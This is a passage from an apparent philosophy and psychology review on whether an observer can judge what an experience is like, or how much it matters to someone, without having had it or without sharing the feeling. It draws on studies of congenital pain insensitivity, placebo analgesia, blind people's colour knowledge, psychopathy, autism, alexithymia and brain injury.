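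People can learn something about an experience they haven't had from what others say about it. Cath, in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, notes that philosophers often say nobody can learn what an experience is like from a book, yet readers keep buying books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*. Paul Faulkner thinks testimony has limits here. His example in *Communicating your point of view* (2022) is childbirth, which arguably nobody can come to know simply by reading a birth story. Even so, a birth story can tell the reader that the mother would never do it again without an epidural, which is useful evidence about what she values.

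Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make a similar point with a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. Someone who hasn't looked can still know that it would be good to look, so they know at least roughly how good the experience is without knowing what it is like.

Paul replies that people facing such choices want to choose based on what their lives will be like, and that an authentic choice requires them to assign the value themselves rather than take it from others. Even if this is right, it concerns people making choices about their own lives. A doctor trying to find out how bad dialysis is for her patient wants to know the value he gives it, not to assign one herself, and his testimony is the kind of evidence she needs.

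Testimony from other patients is less helpful. Sarah Moss gives the example of a woman who hears that half of all mothers found childbirth miraculous. She might refuse an epidural, and if only a tenth of the mothers who refused one found it miraculous, she can't conclude that her own chance is a half. Similarly, an observer who knows only what dialysis is like for most people can't conclude that it is like that for this man. If the observer had also been on dialysis, that would add only one more case.

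Nomy Arpaly describes how having had similar feelings can even make someone understand an experience less well. Families sometimes refuse to believe a depressed relative's account of depression because they are too confident that they can imagine it. Presumably they have all been sad and assume that depression is just more sadness. A person who knew they couldn't imagine depression might have listened.

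### Feeling as a way of noticing what matters

Mark Johnston's *The Authority of Affect* (2001) gives a different argument, that feelings are how people find out about value in the first place. He begins with letters of recommendation, where formulaic praise is unconvincing because it contains only what any admirer would say. Someone who is really taken with a colleague notices particular things about them, sometimes including flaws. Johnston concludes that people can see the specific ways something is appealing or repellent only if they respond to it with feeling. Without the right feelings, they become "aspect-blind", and the world looks more neutral to them than it is.

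Johnston thinks that knowing the particular way in which a garden is beautiful takes something like sensing, as knowing cherry red does. He doesn't deny that someone without feelings could learn that the garden is beautiful. He also doesn't require strong emotion. He says emotions usually come later, once a person already feels drawn to a thing or repelled by it, and he allows that a cool appraisal is sometimes the appropriate response.

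Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, makes a related claim about emotions proper. If a huge dog leaps at you on a mountain path, your fear represents it as dangerous, much as your eyes represent it as large, and you don't have to make a judgement first. Whiting (2012), in *Are Emotions Perceptual Experiences of Value?*, argues against this comparison because emotions have nothing suitable to sense with, as sight has the eyes. Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, accepts that feelings may disclose values but doubts Johnston's claim that people literally sense them. He thinks Johnston's rivals, who hold that people project their feelings onto a neutral world, could explain the same facts equally well.

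More importantly for value inference, Johnston and Tappolet mainly discuss how someone finds out that a thing is good or dangerous, not how someone finds out that another person cares about it. A doctor who finds gardening dull can still learn that her patient loves his garden. Johnston remarks that what attracts vultures doesn't attract people, yet someone who studies vultures can learn which carcasses they prefer without finding any of them appetising. His example of letters of recommendation also shows how an observer might learn what someone else values. A reader can tell from the detail in a letter that its writer admires the candidate, without sharing that admiration.

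Aspect-blindness could still cause mistakes when an observer has to generalise. Suppose the man on dialysis loves his garden because it is overgrown and he planted most of it with his late wife. An observer who knows only that he values "a garden" might predict he would be happy with the neat courtyard of a nursing home. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to know which features of the garden matter to him. Someone who is moved by old gardens might think of those features sooner, but other observers could learn about them by asking him.

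Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher, applies a similar idea to medicine in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001). Doctors have traditionally aimed for detached concern, which means caring about patients without becoming emotionally involved. Halpern argues that a doctor's emotional attunement to a patient guides her attention and imagination, so she notices which remarks matter and asks about them. On this account, a doctor who notices that her patient has stopped mentioning his garden is more likely to ask about it if the silence makes her uneasy. Halpern adds that patients tell more to doctors who seem moved by what they hear.

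The second advantage may not require the doctor to feel anything. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) describes how some doctors use "surface acting" to behave empathically without having the reaction itself. If the acting convinces patients, they may tell these doctors just as much. Newton also thinks doctors need to blunt their affective empathy somewhat, because too much interferes with good care, but warns against becoming callous. If Halpern is right that empathy guides attention, that role is harder to replace, since a doctor who doesn't notice a remark won't ask about it. But Halpern's claim is about how humans direct their attention, and an explicit instruction can sometimes direct it instead, as it did for SM.

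### The premise that carries the argument

An argument from missing experience to inaccurate inference needs the following steps.

1. The observer has never had a certain kind of experience.
2. So the observer doesn't know what it is like.
3. Anyone who doesn't know what an experience is like will misjudge how much it matters to someone else, whatever other evidence they have.
4. So the observer will misjudge how much it matters.

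Mary's story is a reason to accept the second step, and many philosophers accept some version of that step. The argument depends most on the third step, which neither the story nor Paul's book establishes. The story doesn't mention value, and Paul's book is about what people can know about their own futures.

As it stands, the third step looks false. Knowing what a pain is like is different from knowing how much someone would give up to avoid it, and there are ways of finding out the second by asking. Health economists use one called the time trade-off. They ask a patient how many years in full health, $x$, would be worth the same to her as $t$ years in her present condition, and estimate the value of a year in that condition as

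$$v = \frac{x}{t}$$

where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. If a woman with chronic back pain says that seven healthy years would be worth the same to her as ten years with the pain, then $v$ is 0.7. A researcher who has never been in pain can do this sum. He can also predict that, with ten years to live as she is, she would accept an operation that left her eight healthy years and refuse one that left her six.

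Her answer is evidence of what she values, not proof. She may have forgotten what life without pain was like, or said seven because it sounded reasonable. But every observer faces these problems, including one who has back pain.

A weaker third step is more plausible. Observers who don't know what an experience is like may judge how good or bad it is accurately when the other person has told them about it or visibly reacts, but misjudge it when they know only the situation. Unlike the original version, this can be tested on people.

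### People born unable to feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel physical pain, so they are the closest real parallel to Mary, with pain in place of color. According to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but they don't sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue. They often get wounds, burns and broken bones without noticing.

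Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well 12 of these patients judged other people's pain, compared with a larger control group. The patients showed no discomfort, grimacing or withdrawal when the researchers pinched them, pricked them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius to their limbs and faces (Neurocritic, 2006, *Misery and Empathy*). Their condition affected the small nerve fibres that carry pain signals from the body, so the problem did not originate in the brain systems that some scientists link to mirroring.

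The participants judged pain from three kinds of evidence.

- *Descriptions.* They rated imagined situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, on a scale from 1 to 10. The patients' ratings of how much these would hurt other people didn't differ from the controls'.
- *Faces.* They judged pain from facial expressions. The patients were about as likely as the controls to see pain in them.
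- *Accidents.* They watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on their back or a gymnast falling from the horizontal bar, and rated how much each one hurt. The clips didn't show the injured person's face or include any cries. Here the patients gave significantly lower ratings, varied more among themselves, and reacted with less distress.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about emotional empathy, which measures how much people say they tend to share others' feelings. The patients scored about the same as the controls. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both faces and accidents, but the controls showed no such correlation.

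The first two results count against the third step in its original form. People who had never been in pain knew how much a dentist's drill would hurt someone, presumably because they had heard others talk about it. They also recognised pain in faces, although they had never grimaced in pain themselves. This is hard to explain if observers recognise an expression by recalling the feeling that goes with it.

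The accident clips support the weaker version. The clips were silent and included no description or reaction, and people who had never felt pain tended to give lower ratings. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to a case in which an observer must judge from the situation alone how bad something is for someone.

However, the patients lacked experience of pain, not affective empathy in general. As a group, they said they shared other people's feelings as much as anyone. The correlation suggests that those who did so most partly made up for their lack of pain experience, as Danziger and colleagues concluded. They thought that a normal experience of pain isn't necessary for perceiving others' pain, but that without it an observer might greatly underestimate the pain unless they were empathic enough. On that reading, the study is evidence that someone can judge how bad an experience is without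 having had it, and some evidence that affective empathy helps.

The correlation comes from only 12 people, and it could have other causes. People who call themselves empathic might choose higher numbers on any scale to do with suffering, or pay more attention. One might expect a preference for high numbers to produce the same correlation among the controls, but their ratings of the clips varied less, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

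Another problem is that the researchers compared the patients' ratings with those of ordinary observers, not with reports from the injured people themselves, such as the skateboarder. The patients probably did underestimate the pain, since ordinary observers can draw on their own experience of falling. But ordinary observers could have overestimated it, and the study can't show how far off either group was.

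### How they might do it

In 2009 Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of 13 people with congenital insensitivity to pain and 13 controls while they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. In both groups, other people's pain activated the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, which also respond when people are in pain themselves (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). Danziger told Science News that the team had expected a huge difference between the groups and "saw the contrary" (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

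When a brain area responds both to a person's own pain and to other people's, researchers often conclude that the observer is mirroring the pain. The patients' scans are a reason for caution, because the same areas responded even though the patients couldn't have been reviving a pain they had never had. Danziger's team suggested that these areas may respond to how emotionally unpleasant the scene is. The same caution applies to Wicker's experiment on disgust. However, Danziger's scans didn't rule out mirroring elsewhere in the brain. For example, the team couldn't measure the amygdala because nearby bone interfered with the signal.

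The groups also differed. In the controls, but not the patients, more activity in the two areas went with more physical arousal. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas along the midline of the brain, which help people take another person's perspective. Danziger said empathy was "far from automatic" for the patients, and thought they might be relating the pain they saw to emotional pain they had felt themselves, such as grief or rejection.

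If that is right, the patients were doing something like what Martha does with cherry red. They had never felt a broken leg, but they had been miserable, and they could use that to estimate how bad a broken leg would be. Other people do this too. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who wasn't involved in the study, asked how people empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain. The patients show that an observer can judge how bad an experience is without having had it, but they can't show whether a mind that had never suffered could do the same, because all of them had other bad experiences to draw on.

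### Dulling the observer's own pain

People born unable to feel pain have had a lifetime to find other ways of understanding it. Researchers can avoid this complication by temporarily reducing pain in healthy people and seeing whether they react differently to other people's pain.

In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier, 2017), an anaesthetist hypnotised 20 volunteers so that their right hands felt less pain, and the researchers kept the data from 17 of them. Under hypnosis, the volunteers tolerated heat on average 1.3 degrees higher before they called it painful. Photographs of hands in painful surgical situations normally produced more activity than photographs of painless ones in brain areas including the amygdala and the anterior insula, but this difference disappeared under hypnosis.

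The researchers couldn't collect ratings of how painful the photographs looked, and the volunteers' only task was to press a button when they saw a left hand. So hypnosis changed how their brains responded, but nobody knows whether it changed what they thought the other person was feeling.

In a series of studies by Rütgen and colleagues, participants took a pill that they believed was a painkiller (summarised in Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*). They then saw cues showing how painful a stimulus another person was receiving, and rated that person's pain and how unpleasant it was to witness. They gave lower ratings than a control group who had taken no pill, and showed less activity in two of the brain areas involved in the emotional side of pain. These effects disappeared when the researchers blocked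 the body's own opioids with the drug naltrexone. Other researchers later got similar ratings with real painkillers.

These experiments show that people's own pain affects how they respond to pain in others, but not that it makes their judgements accurate. The people who took the pill saw the same cues as the people who didn't, but rated the pain differently, so at least one group must have been wrong about how much the other person was suffering. If an observer thinks your injury hurts less because she has taken a painkiller, her judgement partly reflects her own state, much as it would if she projected her own preferences onto you. She may also be making an inference without sharing a feeling. If a shock barely hurt her, she might conclude that it barely hurts you.

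Hartmann and colleagues wanted to know how specific the effect was. If people judge a crushed finger by simulating the pain in their own corresponding finger, numbing one hand should reduce their response to injuries to that hand in particular. The researchers preregistered this prediction, publishing it before they collected any data.

Researchers rubbed an inactive gel on both of the participants' hands and said that the gel on the right hand was a powerful local anaesthetic. Then they gave electric shocks to both hands and secretly made the shocks to the right hand weaker, so that the gel seemed to work. They excluded 20 of the 78 recruits because the placebo didn't work on them, and 13 for other reasons. The remaining 45 looked at pictures of everyday accidents to someone's left or right hand while the researchers scanned their brains.

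Neither the ratings nor the scans showed the predicted difference between the hands. The researchers had aimed to recruit enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Unplanned analyses suggested that the placebo had a general effect on empathy. They also showed more activity in the anterior insula for pictures of right hands, not less. The evidence for a general effect is weak because every participant had received the placebo, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

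The null result makes it less likely that people work out others' pain by simulating the sensation in the same part of the body. If the observer's own pain system contributes, it more likely supplies a general sense that something is unpleasant. That fits the patients who have never had a broken leg but know how it feels to be miserable.

### What blind people know about colour

Researchers have tested what people born blind learn about colour from others in more detail than what people who have never felt physical pain learn about pain. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues carried out two of the most informative studies on colour.

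In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 people who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort and compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on colour if they had learned how animals look by remembering descriptions. Instead, they seemed to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was and where it lived, which works well for features such as feathers but poorly for colour.

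In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but understood equally well why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Both groups also applied this understanding to imaginary objects that nobody could have described to them. Blind people had learned a working theory of colour from language but missed some particular facts, presumably because sighted people seldom mention what everyone around them can see.

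Danziger's patients showed a similar pattern. They knew how much drilling hurts because people complain about dentists, but few people discuss how much it hurts to fall off a horizontal bar. Part of what the patients lacked may have been information that nobody had given them, rather than something they could learn only by feeling pain.

The comparison with colour has limits, because how pain feels is a large part of why it matters. Someone can know that stop signs are red, and what red means on a road, without knowing how red looks, and this gap doesn't affect whether they should stop. A person who understood everything about pain except how it feels would be missing much of the reason people want to avoid it, even if they could predict very well what people would do to avoid it.

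But the comparison also shows that having had a similar experience helps less than people might expect. A sighted person can look at a particular car to find out its colour, but someone who has been in pain can't look at another person's pain in that way. They can only remember their own, which may be a poor guide to how much a man of 84 minds spending three days a week on a machine.

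## What do psychopathy, autism and alexithymia show about feeling and understanding?

Danziger's patients had never felt physical pain, but they said they shared other people's feelings as much as anyone does. To test whether understanding others requires affective empathy, researchers would need to study people who share others' feelings very little. Many psychologists have thought people with psychopathy fit this description.

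Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotions and manipulation with impulsive and often criminal behaviour. Psychologists who work in prisons usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has 20 items that a trained rater scores from an interview and the prisoner's files. People outside prison also have psychopathic traits to varying degrees, and researchers usually measure these with questionnaires.

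According to the textbook account, a person with psychopathy knows what you are feeling but doesn't feel it with you. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication, and autistic people supposedly find it hard to work out what others think but respond with ordinary feeling once they know.

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, because each group lacks an ability that the other has. If people with psychopathy understand others well while feeling little, then understanding doesn't require feeling. But a mild general impairment could also produce their scores if tests of feeling are harder than tests of understanding, because it would lower scores only on the harder tests. Autistic people's scores would rule out that explanation if they do badly on the tests of understanding and well on the tests of feeling. On their own, those scores would show only that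 feeling isn't enough for understanding.

### The classic study

In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies (serious conduct problems and callousness), 23 had conduct problems without much callousness, 21 were autistic, and 31 had none of these difficulties.

Two tasks tested whether the boys understood what others were thinking. In one, a boy in a story hides chocolate, and participants say where a girl thinks it is and where the boy thinks she will look. In the other, participants describe cartoons in which two triangles move as if one were, for example, tricking the other. To test feeling, the researchers asked the boys to imagine attacking another child and to rate how much they would care about the results, including the victim feeling bad. The boys also rated how much fear, guilt and other emotions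 they would feel in various situations.

The results matched the textbook account. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear than the comparison boys and said they would care less about a victim they had attacked to get something. Their scores on the two thinking tasks didn't differ significantly from the comparison group's. The autistic boys did worse than the comparison boys on both thinking tasks, but reported ordinary levels of fear and care for victims.

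However, a real difference between groups may not reach statistical significance. The chocolate story was too easy to be informative, since every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks and even the autistic boys averaged 13.2 out of 14. When the boys described what the triangles intended, the comparison group averaged 13.75, the autistic group 11.19 and the group with psychopathic tendencies 12.26, which is slightly closer to the autistic group's average. The gap between the boys with psychopathic tendencies and the comparison boys was about 0.6 standard deviations, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. Intelligence might also explain the gap, because the boys with psychopathic tendencies had an average IQ of 87, compared with 100 for the comparison boys.

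The researchers also did not measure affective empathy in the strict sense. They measured how much a boy would care about hurting someone, which is empathic concern, and neither thinking task tested whether he could tell what anyone felt or valued. The study is therefore evidence that boys who care little about others can follow other people's beliefs and tricks, but much weaker evidence that someone who shares no feelings can work out what others care about.

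*Dissecting empathy* (Lockwood, Bird and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring shared feeling by asking 110 healthy adults to rate how they felt while looking at photographs of emotional faces. Participants with more psychopathic traits reported sharing the emotions in the photographs less (a correlation of −0.26) but described the triangle cartoons about as well as the others (−0.05). Participants with more autistic traits described the cartoons a little worse (−0.21) and reported sharing the emotions only slightly less (−0.10).

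A standard test for comparing correlations suggests that psychopathic traits probably do relate differently to feeling than to understanding (p ≈ 0.04), but for autistic traits the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). So this study supports the psychopathy half of the double dissociation, which matters most for the argument. But the effects are small, and people who responded more strongly to the faces also tended to describe the cartoons better (0.40), so feeling and understanding weren't independent.

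### Do people with psychopathy understand others as well as anyone?

Psychopaths' ability to manipulate people is weaker evidence that they understand them than is often assumed. A con artist who tries the same flattery on everyone needs it to work only now and then, and the people who see through him don't become his victims.

Tests give better evidence. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, gave 204 inmates of a Spanish prison the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. In this test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes each person's state of mind. The researchers assessed psychopathy in two ways and found no clear link between either assessment and the test scores. The only significant correlation was that inmates with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle did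 slightly better, and it disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, because older inmates did worse on the test.

Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, found something similar in 227 people who were not in prison. Those with more psychopathic traits rated their own understanding of others lower, but were no worse at identifying what people in photographs were feeling.

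But Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies, with 7,463 participants in total, that tested mindreading with tasks rather than questionnaires. They found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse both on tasks about thoughts and on tasks about feelings. Callous and manipulative traits were associated with a larger impairment than impulsive and antisocial traits were.

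These findings are compatible if the impairment is small. A study of 204 people can't reliably distinguish a correlation of −0.1 from zero, but a meta-analysis of several thousand can. Easy tests may also miss an impairment. Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel (2017), in *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*, showed 55 healthy adults a short film and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. This is closer to everyday mindreading than judging photographs of eyes. People with more psychopathic traits tended to make more mistakes, especially if they also had more autistic traits, but with 55 participants, any result about combinations of traits is uncertain.

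Song and colleagues' results give defenders of affective empathy some support, because the traits closest to a lack of feeling were associated with the worst understanding. They don't show that the lack of feeling caused the poor understanding, because someone who doesn't care about other people may not try very hard at a test about them. Still, it is probably wrong to say that psychopathy has no effect on understanding.

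Some people with psychopathy may also judge others' feelings correctly in an unusual way. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two studies in which people with psychopathy or similar traits judged others' feelings as well as other people did but showed different brain activity. In one, callous adolescents had a weaker amygdala response while they looked at cartoons and judged what the characters felt. This might mean that they judged without using their own feelings, or only that the cartoons affected them less. The researchers didn't separate the response to seeing the cartoons from the response to making the judgement.

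### Do people with psychopathy lack feeling?

People with psychopathy are a counterexample only if they also share other people's feelings much less than most people do. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of healthy volunteers and found a correlation of −0.347 between psychopathic traits and affective empathy. The review describes earlier findings on psychopathy and cognitive empathy as contradictory, with some researchers reporting impairment and others reporting normal or even heightened ability.

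Squaring the correlation of −0.347 gives about 0.12, so psychopathic traits account for about 12% of the variation in affective empathy. Many people with strong psychopathic traits must therefore share other people's feelings about as much as anyone else does. Even the 12% is partly due to overlap between the questionnaires, since those for psychopathy include questions about callousness and those for empathy include nearly the same questions. The psychopathy questionnaire that Utanğaç and Lander used has a subscale for affective empathy, so scores for the two were bound to be related.

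Psychopathy is also a mixture of traits that relate to empathy in different ways. Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, gave questionnaires to 515 people. Those who scored high on meanness reported less cognitive and affective empathy, while those who scored high on disinhibition, which includes impulsiveness and poor planning, reported less cognitive empathy but not less affective empathy. The textbook combination of good understanding and little shared feeling appeared only in people who scored high on boldness. But boldness includes confidence, and these people were rating their own understanding, so they may have overrated it.

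In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), Larsen and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist and found little evidence that people with psychopathy lack empathy. "The most consistently replicated effects were nulls," they write, in a passage quoted in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*. They suspect many of the significant results came from researchers trying several ways of analysing their data. By contrast, Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024), cite two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, slightly larger for affective empathy.

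If Larsen and colleagues are right, people with psychopathy would share others' feelings about as much as anyone else, so psychopathy can't show that understanding is possible without feeling. Critics of the necessity claim therefore need more than normal scores on tests of understanding. They also need good evidence that the same people share others' feelings much less than usual, and that evidence is weaker than the textbooks suggest.

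### Reading minds only when asked

Some of the contradictory results might make sense if people with psychopathy can infer other people's mental states but often don't. In 2018 Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers tested this idea on 106 men in an American prison. The men looked at pictures of a cartoon avatar standing in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes the avatar faced all the dots, and sometimes some were behind it. The men had to say how many dots they could see, or how many the avatar could see.

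Most people take longer to count the dots they can see when an avatar can see a different number. The usual explanation is that they automatically work out what the avatar sees, without being asked, and this interferes with their own count. Men with higher psychopathy scores showed less of this interference, but when the researchers asked them to take the avatar's view, they did so as well as the other men.

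Other researchers doubt that the task measures perspective-taking. Langton (2018), in *I Don't See It Your Way*, replaced the avatar with photographs of people and then with a real person in the room. The interference persisted even when barriers stopped the other person from seeing the dots, so participants can't have been working out what that person saw. The results instead fit the explanation that people's attention follows the direction someone is facing. Rubio-Fernandez, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, reduced the task's memory demands and found no sign of automatic perspective-taking in children or adults.

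If these critics are right, nobody computes the avatar's view automatically, and the prisoners with high psychopathy scores may just have paid less attention to where the avatar was looking. That more modest finding still suggests that other people attract less of their attention, and someone who doesn't notice another person is unlikely to wonder what that person wants.

The neuroscientists Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola suggest distinguishing the ability to empathise from the propensity to do so. They had worked on a brain-imaging study in which offenders with psychopathy watched films of hands, for example caressing or hurting each other. Utanğaç and Lander report that such offenders showed less spontaneous activity than other people in brain regions linked to empathy, but similar activity when researchers told them to empathise. The same pattern may hold for children. *Thinking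 about Others’ Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, cites earlier work suggesting that such boys have the basic ability to infer what is in other people's minds but use it less.

This distinction suggests that affective empathy affects how often people try to work out what others want, rather than how well they do it. A doctor who feels uneasy when her patient stops mentioning his garden starts to wonder why. Another doctor might feel nothing and never wonder, yet answer correctly as soon as a nurse asks what the patient wants. Halpern's claim that emotion guides a doctor's attention fits this view, as does the case of SM, who recognised fear normally once someone told her to look at the eyes.

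It also means laboratory tests may overestimate how well people with psychopathy understand others in everyday life. The researcher tells everyone to think about someone's state of mind, which hides the difference in how often people do so unprompted. Outside the laboratory, a person who seldom thinks about what others want will often get it wrong, even if they could do well by trying.

### Knowing what is morally wrong

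Inferring mental states from a pair of eyes or a triangle's movements is very different from knowing what people care about. Research on moral judgement comes somewhat closer to testing that knowledge. Psychologists distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, from conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but wearing pyjamas would not.

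In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that offenders with psychopathy failed to draw this distinction, treating breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs. But prisoners who want to look reformed have a reason to call everything seriously wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed that reason by telling 109 offenders in advance that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asking them to identify which ones. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

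In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small differences in moral judgement linked to psychopathy. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Larsen, they write that these differences "are by no means robust" and don't fit the popular belief that psychopaths profoundly lack moral values.

People with psychopathy therefore seem to know, roughly as well as others, that hurting someone matters in a way that breaking a dress code doesn't. Shared feeling seems to contribute little to this knowledge about values. But the knowledge is very general, like the surrogates' knowledge that nearly everyone would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Someone with psychopathy could know that hitting is wrong without knowing whether a particular man would rather stop dialysis.

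### Autism and alexithymia

The textbook account of autism has also changed. Researchers used to think autistic people had various emotional difficulties, including trouble recognising emotions in faces and weak responses to other people's pain. In 2013, the psychologists Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook argued that many of these difficulties come from alexithymia, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. Someone with alexithymia may notice a tight chest and not know whether they are anxious, angry or ill. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with a much smaller share of other people, but it isn't part of autism.

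In a 2010 experiment, Bird and colleagues scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful shocks. The anterior insula responded less in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic. Cook, Bird and colleagues later reported that alexithymia, rather than autism, predicted who had trouble recognising facial expressions.

Alexithymia doesn't explain everything that researchers have attributed to autism. Lockwood and colleagues found that people with more alexithymia responded less to emotional faces but didn't describe the triangle cartoons significantly worse. People with more autistic traits did describe the cartoons worse, and alexithymia didn't explain why. So alexithymia seems to affect how people respond to others' feelings more than how they work out others' thoughts and intentions.

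Alexithymia may be more informative than psychopathy for the dispute about empathy. In Goldman's version of simulation theory, observers must look inward and recognise the state they have simulated. People with alexithymia, who have trouble recognising their own emotions, should therefore be worse at recognising other people's, and Cook and colleagues found that they were.

A theory-theorist can also explain this result. To recognise anxiety in themselves or anyone else, people need a good grasp of what anxiety is and how it differs from anger. A poor grasp of these concepts would cause them to misjudge both their own emotions and other people's, even if they didn't use one to judge the other.

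Burghart and colleagues think that alexithymia might also help explain the lack of empathy in psychopathy. They gave questionnaires to 315 people from the community and 50 patients in a forensic hospital. In both groups, the results were consistent with the idea that people with more psychopathic traits understand their own emotions less well and therefore empathise less. But everyone answered all the questionnaires at about the same time, so the study can't show what causes what. Its empathy score also combined empathic concern, perspective-taking and identification with fictional characters, none of which is affective empathy in the strict sense. People with alexithymia are also unreliable at reporting their own feelings on a questionnaire.

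### Who is misreading whom?

Even the claim that autistic people have trouble understanding others now looks too simple. Simon Baron-Cohen, the psychologist who popularised it, has since found in large studies that roughly 40% to 60% of autistic people have normal or above-average scores on some tests of empathy and mindreading. Several teams have also failed to replicate famous results from tests like the chocolate story.

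In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they have different experiences and ways of communicating. He called this the double empathy problem. Psychologists noticed only the difficulty autistic people had because most of their tests asked autistic people to interpret non-autistic ones. Non-autistic people might also look impaired if a test asked them what an autistic person was feeling.

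If Milton is right, accuracy depends partly on how alike the observer and the other person are. Simulation theorists would expect this, since people can use their own minds as models only of minds that work in similar ways. Theory-theorists can also explain it, because people learn most about the kind of people they grow up with. Neither explanation requires the observer to share the other person's feelings.

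Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea by having people pass a story along a chain, one person at a time, and counting how many details survived. In a 2020 study of 72 people, chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people kept more details than mixed chains. In 2025, they repeated the test with 311 people and found no difference between the three kinds of chain, although how much people said they enjoyed the exchange still depended partly on who they were paired with.

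The larger study counts against a general breakdown in communication between autistic and non-autistic people, but passing on a story doesn't require much mindreading. Other research gives more support to Milton's claim that the two groups misread each other than to the further claim that autistic people understand each other especially well. In either case, a low score on a test of understanding may partly reflect whom the test-taker was asked about.

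### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

People who lose some of their emotional responses through brain damage offer another test. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, often disturbs people's emotions. Gillespie and colleagues cite several studies in which patients with this damage had trouble understanding what others felt, but not what others believed.

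A defender of affective empathy could take this as evidence that people use their own emotions to understand other people's. But the region may also have two separate functions, both of which are disrupted by damage. In 2009 Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported a different pattern, in which ventromedial damage reduced cognitive empathy, while damage to another frontal area, the inferior frontal gyrus, reduced affective empathy and made it harder to recognise emotions in others. Patients with inferior frontal damage could still follow what people believed, so they seem to have lost the ability to share and recognise feelings but kept other kinds of understanding.

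Clements, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury*, cite Shamay-Tsoory's team among those who measured affective empathy with questions about concern and personal distress. Their meta-analysis combined 29 studies of people with many kinds of brain injury. These patients rated their cognitive empathy 0.68 standard deviations lower than healthy people rated theirs, and their affective empathy 0.43 lower. In the four studies of frontal damage, cognitive empathy was 1.43 standard deviations lower.

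On these figures, brain injury damages understanding more than feeling, the reverse of the textbook account of psychopathy. But all 29 studies used questionnaires, and brain injuries can reduce people's insight into their own difficulties. The patients were adults who had spent years learning about other people before their injuries, so their results can't show whether someone needs affective empathy to learn about others in the first place.

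Researchers have sometimes treated people with prefrontal damage as a model for psychopathy. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed brain-imaging studies and mostly found no relationship between psychopathy and this part of the brain. So evidence about one group can't easily fill gaps in the evidence about the other.

### Does feeling have to come first?

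Some researchers think people can't learn to understand others without first sharing others' feelings. Brittney Currie describes two versions of this idea in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that empathy first evolved as a purely emotional response, and that understanding developed on top of it. The neuroscientist Jean Decety describes a similar order in childhood, in which babies respond to other people's emotions long before they can reason about those people's minds.

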